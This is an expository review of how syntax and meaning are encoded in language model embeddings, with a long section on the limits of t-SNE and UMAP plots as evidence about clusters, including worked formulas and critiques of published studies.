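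Ravfogel and colleagues had found a projection that brings words with the same role together, and Coenen and colleagues had found one that keeps most information about word senses. But neither study tested whether removing one kind of information leaves the other intact. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) ran this test on DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and repeated it on the much smaller Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B.

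### Averages for syntax and for meaning

Acevedo and colleagues used about 2,100 English sentences of six to ten words, which the chatbot Gemini wrote to fit 96 part-of-speech patterns. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" both fit the pattern article, adjective, noun, past-tense verb, preposition, article, noun. Two such sentences, which share a pattern but not a meaning, are syntax twins. ChatGPT also wrote a paraphrase of each sentence with a different structure. For instance, it changed "We must carefully observe the rules" to "The rules must be followed with care".

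For each sentence, the researchers computed two averages. The syntax centroid, S, is the average vector of other sentences with the same pattern. These sentences are about different things, so their meanings should largely cancel out and leave what the pattern contributes. The semantic centroid, T, is the average vector of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, which share its meaning but not its words. Neither average includes the sentence itself.

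To remove syntax from a sentence vector X, they used the same subtraction as amnesic probing, with S in place of the probe's direction:

X′ = X − ((X · S) / ‖S‖²) S

Suppose vectors had only two numbers and two twins had the vectors (6, 1) and (2, 3). Their centroid S is (4, 2). A third sentence with the same pattern has the vector X = (7, 1). Then X · S = 7 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 30 and ‖S‖² = 16 + 4 = 20, so the part of X along S is 1.5 × (4, 2) = (6, 3). Subtracting that part from X leaves (1, −2), which is perpendicular to S.

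Subtracting S would leave (3, −1), which still has a component along S. Subtracting a whole centroid can also create a false similarity. If a sentence and its paraphrase both have almost no component along the centroid, the subtraction gives them a new component in common. Acevedo and colleagues saw this in the early layers when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation.

A part-of-speech pattern is only a stand-in for syntax. "She cut the bread with a knife" has the same pattern as "He knew the owner of the bank", but "with a knife" modifies the verb "cut", while "of the bank" modifies the noun "owner". The researchers checked examples of every pattern and found that most patterns nearly always had one structure. The experiment can compare different patterns, but not different structures that share a pattern.

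### Syntax throughout, meaning in the middle

The measure of similarity compares neighbourhoods. Take the original sentences as set A and their twins as set B. For each sentence in A, find its nearest neighbour in A, and then see how the twins of those two sentences rank as neighbours in B. If the sentence about the traveler has a neighbour with the same pattern, the twins of both sentences also share that pattern, so they should be close too. With N sentences in each set,

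similarity = 1 − (1/N²) × (sum of ranks in B of nearest neighbours in A + sum of ranks in A of nearest neighbours in B)

If the two sets had nothing in common, the average rank among 2,000 sentences would be about 1,000 and the similarity would be 0. If every nearest neighbour matched, the similarity would be almost exactly 1. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of about 300, which is far better than chance but not a close match.

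A sentence has several token vectors, so the researchers either joined the vectors of its last few tokens end to end, which preserves their order, or averaged them. With joined vectors, the similarity of syntax twins in DeepSeek-V3 was above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging lowered the similarity, as expected if order matters, but it stayed above 0.4. Paraphrase similarity, by contrast, was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly lower again only at the last layer. In Gemma, it peaked much earlier and then dipped.

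The high syntax scores in the first layers are probably not evidence of sentence structure. Static embeddings already reflect a word's usual part of speech, so six of them joined end to end nearly determine the syntactic pattern before attention has combined any words. Each pattern also has a fixed number of words, which the vectors may reflect through the words' positions.

The late rise for paraphrases might also be due to Acevedo and colleagues using only the last three tokens for this comparison. Endings such as "observe the rules" and "followed with care" have little in common until attention has brought in the rest of each sentence. But the results were essentially the same with six tokens, so the choice of three is unlikely to be the main reason.

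Removing a sentence's own syntax centroid took away much of the similarity between twins, and removing its semantic centroid did the same for paraphrases, mostly in the middle layers. Removing centroids from unrelated sentences generally had less effect. But in the middle layers with joined vectors, removing even the wrong syntax centroid had a strong effect, which the researchers don't explain.

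Acevedo and colleagues then removed the semantic centroids from the twins, which remained almost as similar as before. Removing the syntax centroids from the paraphrases made them noticeably less similar, especially in the central layers, though they stayed well above chance. They conclude that syntax is largely independent of meaning in these vectors, while meaning is only partly independent of syntax. They suggest that removing syntax may also remove information that meaning depends on, such as where each noun stands relative to the verb.

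### What the two probes add

Acevedo and colleagues also tested the altered vectors with two probes. The syntax probe is a linear classifier that picks one of the 96 patterns. The meaning probe ranks all the paraphrases by their cosine similarity to a sentence and counts how often the right one is in the top three. Guessing would score about 1% on the first and 0.2% on the second. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3, using the best layer in each case:

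| Removed from the sentence vector | Syntax accuracy | Paraphrase recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Its own semantic centroid | 85% | 66% |
| Its own syntax centroid | 10% | 90% |
| A random semantic centroid | 85% | 83% |
| A random syntax centroid | 81% | 85% |

The pattern was the same in the smaller models, Qwen2 and Gemma. Removing the semantic centroid lowered recall from 91% to 66% in Qwen2 and from 55% to 42% in Gemma, but left syntax accuracy unchanged in both. Removing the syntax centroid reduced syntax accuracy to 1% in both.

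The design of the test may exaggerate the fall in syntax accuracy, which looks like near-total erasure. The researchers trained the classifier on intact twins and applied it to altered sentences without retraining. The centroid they removed from each sentence was the average of the classifier's own training examples for the correct pattern. A linear classifier scores each pattern by how far a vector points in a learned direction, and the direction for the correct pattern probably lies close to that average. Removing the centroid would therefore wipe out the correct pattern's score and leave the other 95 scores largely unchanged. The random control can't rule this out, because removing another pattern's centroid doesn't affect the correct pattern's score. A harder test would remove all 96 centroids from every sentence and train a new classifier on what is left.

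The result for meaning has the opposite weakness, because removing T leaves most of the information that identifies a paraphrase. Recall is still 66%, hundreds of times the chance level. One direction per sentence captures some of the sentence's meaning, but far from all of it.

Removing syntax makes paraphrases less similar by the neighbour measure, but it raises paraphrase recall from 85% to 90% in DeepSeek-V3, from 91% to 92% in Qwen2 and from 55% to 64% in Gemma. Each figure comes from a single run, but recall rose in all three models. If removing syntax damaged a sentence's meaning, we would expect its paraphrase to become harder to find.

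The two measures test different things. Recall compares a sentence directly with its own paraphrase. Because the two have different structures, the syntactic component brings the sentence closer to others with the same structure, so removing it should improve recall. The neighbour measure tests whether sentences that are close to each other have paraphrases that are also close to each other. If ChatGPT tended to turn active sentences with one pattern into passive ones, those sentences would be neighbours because of their syntax, and so would their paraphrases. Part of the similarity that the researchers attribute to meaning would then come from syntax, and removing syntax would lower it without any loss of meaning.

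The researchers' explanation could still be right, because recall hardly tests whether the embeddings capture who did what to whom. Few of the other paraphrases probably contain the same words in different roles, so the words alone will often be enough to identify the right one. The table also reports only the best layer, which could hide lower recall in other layers. The researchers could settle the matter by adding decoys such as "The dog chased the boy" for "The boy chased the dog". Until then, only one of the two measures supports the claim that meaning depends on syntax but not the reverse.

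### The rest of the vector

The projection also gives the share of a sentence vector that lies along a centroid:

share = (X · S)² / (‖X‖² ‖S‖²)

In the two-dimensional example, this is 900 / (50 × 20), or 90%. In DeepSeek-V3, the syntactic and semantic shares together reach roughly 40% at most, in the central layers. The syntactic share is larger in the early layers and the semantic share in the central ones. The two centroids are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1.

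Acevedo and colleagues also cut off extreme values and subtracted the average of all sentences before calculating the 40% share. These steps could matter a great deal, because Li and Subramani found that one or two dimensions account for nearly all the variance in the middle layers of some models.

Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the other 60% or more contains aspects of syntax and meaning that simple averages miss, and information that isn't strictly linguistic. It probably also includes word identity. The twins contain different words and the translations are in different languages, so neither average would show that a sentence contains the English word "rules" rather than "regulations". This component could well be large, since a noun's nearest neighbours in Qwen3-8B are mostly other occurrences of the same noun.

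The proportions also change during training. In saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, the syntax centroid accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early on, and the semantic share grew later.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, offer a theory that may explain both the separate directions and the order of learning. They consider a table with a row for every word and a column for every context, containing a 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and a 0 if not. After subtracting each column's average, they break the table down into independent patterns of variation:

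S̃ = UΣVᵀ

Here S̃ is the adjusted table (not the syntax centroid), the columns of U and V describe how words and contexts relate to each pattern, and Σ contains the patterns' strengths. In a toy language about organisms, the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that training a model to predict the next word aligns its vectors with these patterns, and that the model learns the strongest patterns first. They count grammatical categories among the patterns, so the same process would make both grammar and meaning directions in one space.

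Grammar restricts the next word in almost every context, so it might produce some of the strongest patterns, which would fit the early rise of syntax in Pythia. But the theory assumes each context's vector can take any value, and its main results require vectors with at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. Real language models use much smaller vectors, so the theory is at best an idealised account of them.

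### From sentences to words

The experiments on DeepSeek-V3 concern whole sentences of at most ten words, so they don't show how the embedding of a single word divides up. An earlier study with a similar method did work word by word. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, took stories and generated ten artificial sentences for each real one, replacing its words with others that had the same part of speech and grammatical relation. They kept the sentences whose parse trees were most like the original's, which is a closer match in syntax than a part-of-speech pattern guarantees. They then averaged GPT-2's vectors at each word position. If the vector for a word in sentence w is

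Ψ(w) = ψ + z(w)

where ψ is what all sentences with that syntax share and z(w) is everything else, then averaging over many sentences makes the z terms cancel and leaves ψ.

Linear probes supported this. They could predict a word's part of speech and its depth in the tree from both the averages and the original vectors, but its frequency, static embedding and category of meaning only from the original vectors.

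Caucheteux and colleagues defined meaning as whatever remained after they subtracted the average, so a word's spelling and the style of a text count as meaning. The semantic centroid in the later study is an improvement because it estimates meaning directly. The 2021 study aimed to compare GPT-2 with brain scans of 345 people listening to the stories. Both components predicted activity across wide and overlapping areas of the brain, so the separation in the model's vectors didn't correspond to separate brain regions.

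Shen and colleagues, who reconstruct embeddings from features, measured how much worse the reconstruction became when they left out one set of features:

contribution = error without the feature set − error with all features

Shen and colleagues left out syntactic features to test whether they added anything to what the words already revealed. In both BERT and models of speech, syntactic and lexical features each made an independent contribution. However, the lexical features were static word vectors, which mix a word's form with its meaning, so the result doesn't show whether the lexical contribution came from form or meaning.

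### Separate subspaces for words and concepts

Attention offers a way to separate a word from its meaning. The attention step in each layer has several heads, and each copies certain information from one token's vector to another's. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified two kinds of head that models use to repeat earlier text. Token heads copy the exact next token, while concept heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even one split into several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing").

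They tested this by disabling each set of heads, replacing its output with its average output on other text. In Llama 2 7B, disabling the token heads ruined the model's ability to copy nonsense but left translation intact. Disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at exact copying. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated word for word. The division was less clear in Pythia, and weaker for words that are a single token.

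A second experiment showed that concept heads carry something more abstract than a word. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of these heads while the model was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

The two kinds of head must read different information from the same vectors, and Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used them to extract it. A head multiplies a vector by two matrices, V and then O, to produce what it copies. Adding up these products for 80 concept heads gives a single map:

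L = Σ OV, summed over the 80 heads

"Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces" transforms Llama 2 7B's vectors with a map built from concept heads, the attention heads that copy word meanings. It then tests analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, which should land nearest to Beijing. The right word was the nearest neighbour 80% of the time, against 47% with the unaltered vectors. A similar map built from token heads, which copy the literal tokens, worked best for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either map, but verb forms ending in -s, such as "searches", worked only with the token map, which suggests that some of a word's grammar is stored closer to its spelling than to its meaning.

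Each map succeeds on tasks where the other does badly, which suggests that the two subspaces are separate. Keeping only the 256 strongest of 4,096 directions in each map didn't hurt performance, but this is weaker evidence, since the two subspaces could still share many of their directions. The test was also fairly easy, because the search covered only the words in each task, and every word followed the same opening phrase, such as "She travelled to".

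Concepts may not share a single subspace either. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied facts such as "Osaka is part of Japan" and "a dolphin is a mammal" in four Llama and Qwen models. They learned a linear map from each item's vector to the vector of the category above it. The information occupied about 150 to 250 of the models' 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. Places, people, organisms and other domains mostly had different subspaces, though with a similar internal layout.

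Sakata and colleagues also edited the vectors. When they subtracted the direction for India from the vector for the city of Silvassa and added the one for Japan, Llama 3.1 8B placed the city in Japan. A similar edit failed to make the model treat LeBron James as a tennis player. Averaged over the levels of each hierarchy, such edits worked 35% to 67% of the time in this model, depending on the domain. "The direction for meaning" is therefore a simplification, and removing one direction per sentence should leave much of the meaning in place, as it did in DeepSeek-V3.

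### Do layers run from syntax to meaning?

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) make the related claim that models process syntax first and meaning afterwards. Older language software first labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally determined which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). Tenney and colleagues found the same order in BERT's layers.

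They gave a probe a weighted mixture of all the layers and let it learn the weights. The centre of gravity for a task is

centre = Σ ℓ × s(ℓ)

where s(ℓ) is the weight on layer ℓ and the weights add up to 1. As a second measure, they added the layers one at a time and recorded how much each improved the probe's score. By both measures, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links, semantic roles and coreference.

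These averages don't show how widely a task's information is spread across layers. A task with half its weight on layer 4 and half on layer 20 would have its centre at layer 12, even though layer 12 contributed nothing. Tenney and colleagues found that information for syntactic tasks was concentrated in a few layers, while information for semantic tasks was spread across nearly the whole network. In BERT-large, the probes got most examples right within the first seven of 24 layers. They got 89% of part-of-speech labels right from the input vectors alone.

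The order could also reverse in individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, meaning the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing that got "smoked". In another sentence, the probes first labelled "today" as a date, and later as part of "china today", the name of a television network.

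Later tests have weakened the claim. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, but the weights had several peaks and valleys, and no single layer held all the important information for a task. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) concluded that the separation into layers in BERT "lacks conclusive empirical support". It used a probe that also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and found stronger regularities than those linked to depth.

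Acevedo and colleagues nevertheless describe the pipeline as an emerging consensus and say their results partly confirm it. Their layer profiles support only half of it. Paraphrases do become similar after the early layers, but syntax remains just as visible in the central layers, where meaning is strongest. Li and Subramani similarly found that linear probes could read inflection at every depth. Both results look more like information accumulating across layers than a sequence of stages.

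Some meaning appears early, since even static embeddings group words by meaning. Semantic roles and coreference, the tasks that peak late in the pipeline, involve relations between words, as do many of the differences between a sentence and its near-paraphrases. A model has to combine several words before its vectors can reflect such relations.

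## What a t-SNE plot can show about clusters

A t-SNE plot of embeddings can show which tokens are near each other, but not how distinct the groups are. The same plot can come from groups that are far apart or from groups that barely differ. Voita et al., Ravfogel et al. and Chi et al. used t-SNE plots as evidence about word identity or syntax, and Coenen et al. used UMAP for word senses. The limits of these methods therefore affect every side of the debate.

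### How t-SNE places the points

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. The method first turns the distances between vectors into affinities, which are high for near neighbours and almost zero for distant pairs. It then searches for positions on the page that produce similar affinities.

The affinity of token i for token j is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ over k ≠ i of exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

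where the x's are the embeddings. The denominator makes token i's affinities add up to 1, and the width σᵢ controls how fast affinity falls with distance. Suppose that token i has only two possible neighbours, at distances 1 and 2, and that 2σᵢ² = 1. The numerators are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, so the affinities are about 0.95 and 0.05.

The user doesn't set the widths directly but chooses a perplexity, and t-SNE adjusts each σᵢ until

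perplexity = exp(−Σ over j of p(j|i) ln p(j|i))

Perplexity is roughly a token's effective number of neighbours. A token that divides its affinity equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The usual default is 30 or 50, according to *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019), a guide for biologists.

The effect of perplexity on a t-SNE plot of embeddings depends on how often each word occurs in the sample. A token can have only as many same-word neighbours as there are other occurrences of the word, which also limits the share of its neighbours that can be the same word. At a perplexity of 30, a token can have nearly all its affinity with other tokens of the same noun if that noun occurs 400 times, but usually not if it occurs four times. Two samples from the same layer could therefore produce very different plots if their word frequencies differ.

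To get one number per pair, t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by the number of points, n:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Affinities on the page, where token i has position yᵢ, follow a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ over k ≠ l of (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This is the shape of Student's t-distribution, which gives the method its "t". It falls much more slowly with distance than the exponential, so pairs with low affinity have to sit far apart. In the example, the nearer neighbour has about 20 times the affinity of the farther one. If the nearer one is at distance 0.5 on the page, the farther one has to be at about 4.9 to keep that ratio, because (1 + 4.9²) / (1 + 0.5²) ≈ 20. A ratio of 2 between the original distances has become a ratio of nearly 10. Other points also affect the positions in a full plot, but this is one reason for the wide gaps between groups.

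The mismatch that t-SNE minimises is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ over i ≠ j of pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

It is zero if they agree exactly, and it rises sharply when close neighbours end up far apart. The points usually start in random positions and move in small steps:

step for yᵢ ∝ Σ over j of (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yⱼ − yᵢ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

t-SNE moves two points closer together if their affinity in the plot is too low, and further apart if it is too high. Kobak and Berens compare the points to particles that all repel one another but are also attracted to their nearest neighbours.

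In the first phase, called early exaggeration, t-SNE multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a factor α. Van der Maaten's widely used program sets α to 12 for the first 250 steps. The extra attraction pulls neighbours into tight clumps, which can still move because there is empty space between them. Then α returns to 1 and the clumps spread out. t-SNE can end at any arrangement that no small movement improves. There are usually many such arrangements, so the final plot depends on the starting positions.

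### When groups in the data appear in the plot

Under certain conditions, t-SNE provably displays clusters that exist in the data. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) showed that each sufficiently tight cluster shrinks exponentially fast to a small clump during early exaggeration, but gave only an informal argument that two clumps wouldn't land in the same place. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) tracked the centres of the clumps and proved that, with high probability, they stay apart.

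Their theorem requires clusters that are round and well separated. If b is a typical squared distance within a cluster and γ is a tolerance, then:

- No two points in a cluster may have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), and every point must have at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
- Points in different clusters must have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) b, using the larger b of the two clusters.

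With 10,000 points and γ = 0.1, the squared distance would have to be at least 0.91b between points in the same cluster and at least 1.92b between points in different clusters. On the resulting plot, any two points in the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside it.

Embeddings probably don't meet the first condition. It requires all tokens of "bank" to be about equally far from one another, but two tokens in nearly identical sentences will have nearly identical vectors. A larger γ would allow this but would also require different words to be farther apart.

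In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) checked the conditions on seven data sets with known clusters, trying values of γ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. None of the data sets met the separation condition at any γ, which means none met both conditions. Two of the seven are standard benchmarks for t-SNE, so it can succeed where the theorem doesn't apply.

Both proofs also cover only early exaggeration. They leave out the second phase, which changed the plot considerably in Li and Mossel's experiments (2026, *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*). Li and Mossel also point out that the theory lets α grow in proportion to n, whereas in practice α stays at 12. This is a smaller gap for plots of moderate size, because Linderman and Steinerberger's proof depends mostly on α times the step size, which should be around n/10. The standard settings, an α of 12 and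 a step size of 200, give 2,400, which is large enough for roughly 24,000 points.

The guarantee is also that clustered data will produce a clustered plot, whereas someone looking at a plot needs to infer from it whether the data are clustered. Linderman and Steinerberger offer a partial converse. If the data consist of clusters, and early exaggeration with a large α produces k groups, then there are exactly k clusters. But this assumes that the data are clustered, which is often what we want to find out.

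### The same plot from much weaker clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that no plot can reveal how strong the clusters in the data are. The reason lies in the first formula. Write dᵢⱼ for the distance between tokens i and j, and add a constant C to every squared distance. The affinity becomes

exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + C) / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−(dᵢₖ² + C) / 2σᵢ²)

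= e^(−C/2σᵢ²) exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / [e^(−C/2σᵢ²) Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)]

= p(j|i)

The factor e^(−C/2σᵢ²) cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. This holds for any width, so the perplexity rule selects the same σᵢ as before. Every later step uses only the affinities, so t-SNE draws the same plot from the same starting positions. Multiplying all the distances by a constant doesn't change the plot either, because the widths scale in proportion.

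The silhouette score measures how much this weakens the clusters. For a point whose average distance is a to the rest of its own group and b to the nearest other group, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for a data set is the average over its points. It is close to 1 for compact, distant groups and 0 if the groups are no farther apart than their own members. Suppose that all distances are 1 within groups and 2 between them, and add 100 to the squared distances:

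| Data | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| After adding 100 to squared distances | √101 ≈ 10.05 | √104 ≈ 10.20 | 0.015 |

In the second data set, tokens from different groups are only 1.5% farther apart than tokens from the same group, but the t-SNE plot is still the same.

One easy way to construct such data is to give each token an extra dimension of its own, in which its value is √(C/2) and every other token's value is 0. Any two tokens then differ in two of the extra dimensions, each of which adds C/2 to their squared distance, for a total of C.

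Contextual embeddings may resemble this construction. Each token's vector reflects details of its own sentence, and unrelated details tend to point in nearly perpendicular directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. If such details made up most of every vector, the groups would account for only a small part of the variation, but t-SNE would show the groups as clearly as it would without the details.

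Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this can be useful because it filters out noise. The filtering helps show whether tokens of "bank" share anything that tokens of "storm" lack. But it can hide most of what else is in the embeddings, which makes it harmful for judging what they are mainly arranged by.

Bergam and colleagues proved that for any data set with groups, and any fraction, however small, another data set exists with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity but only that fraction of the original's silhouette score. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data that score almost 0. They built such a counterpart to real measurements of 2,638 cells. Many researchers first shorten their vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. The plots then no longer match exactly, but data with very different silhouette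 scores still produced similar plots.

The theorem by Arora and colleagues, although favourable to t-SNE, is also evidence that clear groups on the page can be very weakly separated in the data. For round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, it requires the centres to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, although each cloud has a radius of about √d. In 4,096 dimensions, that is a separation of 8 between clouds of radius 64. Two points would typically be 90.5 apart in the same cloud and 90.9 apart in different ones, for a silhouette score of about 0.004.

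### Who is near whom

Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change which of two tokens is nearer to a third. In both versions of the example, a token's nearest neighbours all come from its own group. A plot can therefore show nearest neighbours correctly even when it badly misrepresents how separated the groups are.

A t-SNE plot with a separate cluster for each noun would be consistent with the counts of same-word neighbours in Qwen3-8B, but it would not show that word identity accounts for most of the variance.

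A token's nearest neighbours on a t-SNE plot are not a reliable guide to its nearest neighbours in the original space. Kobak and Berens generated 15,500 points from 15 clusters and ran t-SNE with default settings. On average, only 13% of a point's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest on the plot, though this is about 200 times better than chance. All 15 clusters were visible, and most points were in the right one.

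The positions of the clusters relative to each other on the plot were uninformative. Of the four clusters nearest to each cluster in the data, 23% were also among its nearest four on the plot, while random placement would get about 29% right (4 of 14). A cluster of "lender" tokens beside a cluster of "bank" tokens is therefore no evidence that the model places synonyms together. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, a 2025 review of published practice, found that analysts commonly interpret distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve those distances.

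Kobak and Berens recommend starting t-SNE from the first two principal components instead of random positions. This improved the arrangement of the clusters without affecting how well the plot preserved close neighbours.

### Small changes, added points and outliers

Very similar data can also produce completely different plots. Bergam and colleagues proved that any two t-SNE plots of n points can come from two data sets whose squared distances differ by 1%, or by any smaller amount. This is because adding the same constant to all the squared distances in a data set doesn't change its plot. A large enough constant makes the points almost equally distant, so almost equally distant points can produce every possible t-SNE plot. High-dimensional data often come close to this condition, but the theorem concerns differences chosen to change the plot, and random noise may change it much less.

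Adding one point can be enough to hide two clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clouds correctly. When they added a point at the average of all the others, the two groups disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, nearly every point is closer to the average (roughly √2000 ≈ 45 away) than to any other point (roughly √4000 ≈ 63). The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most points, which reduced their affinity with their own clusters.

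Bergam and colleagues got a similar result with 1,024-dimensional RoBERTa embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. When they added 220 points, about 10%, between the articles' clusters, the plot's silhouette score for the topics halved, even though the score counted only the original articles. Ordinary text wouldn't add points in such damaging positions by chance, and each embedding represented a whole article, not a token. But researchers sometimes plot centroids together with the tokens they average, and a centroid is the kind of point that can attract all the points around it.

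t-SNE also hides distant outliers. Adding 1,100 far-off points to the BBC data left the topic clusters intact. A point's affinities add up to 1 however far it lies from the rest, so it is always pulled towards other points. Bergam and colleagues proved that, when the number of points is large, the gap on a plot between an outlier and the other points can't exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the others, or 3.3 units if that diameter is below 1. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the diameter. A few tokens that a model represents very differently from the rest could therefore look like ordinary members of a cluster.

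### Missed and invented clusters

A plot without clusters is weak evidence that the data have none. Yang and colleagues found five data sets, from sources such as forest radar and particle physics, in which t-SNE failed to show the known groups. They had checked that high affinities were concentrated within those groups, so the input contained the information. On the three smallest sets, changing the perplexity from 10 to 150 didn't help.

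Better optimisation didn't help either, because the fault lay in the loss that t-SNE minimises. Another method, stochastic cluster embedding, displayed the groups clearly, but its plots had a higher t-SNE loss than the plots that missed them. None of the five data sets contained language, so the study doesn't show how often t-SNE misses groups in word embeddings.

Li and Mossel found an extreme case of the same problem. If all the points are equally far apart, the best possible plot puts them all in the same place. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the best plot puts nearly all of them in a tiny region. In practice, t-SNE may stop at a worse arrangement that avoids this, or its clusters may still be visible after zooming in.

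t-SNE can also produce clusters from data that have none. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, studied data that are symmetric around a centre, such as a single round cloud. They argue that infinitely many different arrangements leave t-SNE with no direction to move in, some of them with spurious clusters. The full result depends on two unproved conjectures, and it doesn't show how often t-SNE would stop at such an arrangement.

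t-SNE can also distort a smooth range of points. When Linderman and Steinerberger ran it on a simple line in three dimensions, the random start left the line tangled. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, describe a related problem in genetics, where a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one population's cluster instead of between the two clusters. Tokens with a meaning between two senses could be misplaced in the same way, which would make the senses look more distinct than they are.

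### What carries over to UMAP

UMAP works on similar principles to t-SNE but pulls neighbouring points together more strongly. De Bodt and colleagues say that this makes its clusters more compact and pronounced. This matters for Coenen and colleagues' well-known maps of "die" and "class", which are appealing partly because of the gaps between senses.

Bergam and colleagues repeated several of their experiments with UMAP. The real cell data and the impostor again produced similar groups, but in different positions, so the invariance is only approximate. Small changes to points that were almost equally distant from one another again led to very different plots. Adding a single point changed the plot less than in t-SNE, but adding several could still change the clusters' shapes considerably. UMAP also failed to separate outliers from the clusters, often placing them deep inside one, whereas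 t-SNE tended to leave them at the edge.

UMAP can produce the same false pattern on every run, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that a pattern is real. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran it 1,000 times on a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, which has no clusters. The plots were almost identical, and all had the same false patches of high and low density. On another data set, the number of apparent clusters changed between runs, which is a warning sign that they may not be real. Nylund and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to the data or leaving some points out before each run. Noise of 1% to 5% reduced the false patterns without much harm to the plots' measured quality.

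### Maps as a source of ideas

The plots can still be useful. De Bodt and colleagues, a group of 21 researchers that includes UMAP's lead developer, defend them as tools for exploration and compare them to microscopes. In their own work, such maps have revealed duplicate samples, incorrect labels and a cluster of retracted papers that nobody was looking for. They also argue that clustering algorithms can distort data even more, because these algorithms force every point into one of several separate groups.

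In their text example, they plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, using 768-number vectors from a language model. t-SNE and UMAP both showed many clusters with recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics. A plot of the first two principal components was a blur that hid these topics, because those components accounted for only 6.6% of the variance.

But de Bodt and colleagues also say that nobody should base a definitive scientific claim on a two-dimensional plot. They advise against running further analysis, such as clustering, on the plotted positions, and recommend testing any pattern independently. Damrich and Hamprecht, who analyse how UMAP works in *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), likewise warn against overconfidence in its plots.

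### From a plot of embeddings to evidence

Choices such as how to colour a plot can matter as much as the method used to make it. If a researcher looks at the clusters first and then searches for a label that fits, one will often fit by chance. With 20 unrelated labels, each with a 5% probability of seeming to match, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Wikipedia map is an extreme case. Its colours were bound to match because they come from clusters that an algorithm found in the UMAP plot itself. De Bodt and colleagues say that the colours only annotate the picture, but a reader could easily mistake them for confirmation of the clusters.

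The choice of words raises a similar problem. Coenen and colleagues could map any word, and a word with three distinct clusters makes a better illustration than one whose points run together. Their maps of "die" and "class" don't show how many other words would separate as clearly. Their scores on the SemCor texts are better evidence because they cover many words, though BERT's advantage there was modest.

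Showing only one perplexity and one random start also makes it more likely that the pattern in a t-SNE plot is due to chance. The evidence would be more convincing with words and labels chosen beforehand and plots from several perplexities, random starts and slightly altered samples, including the less attractive plots.

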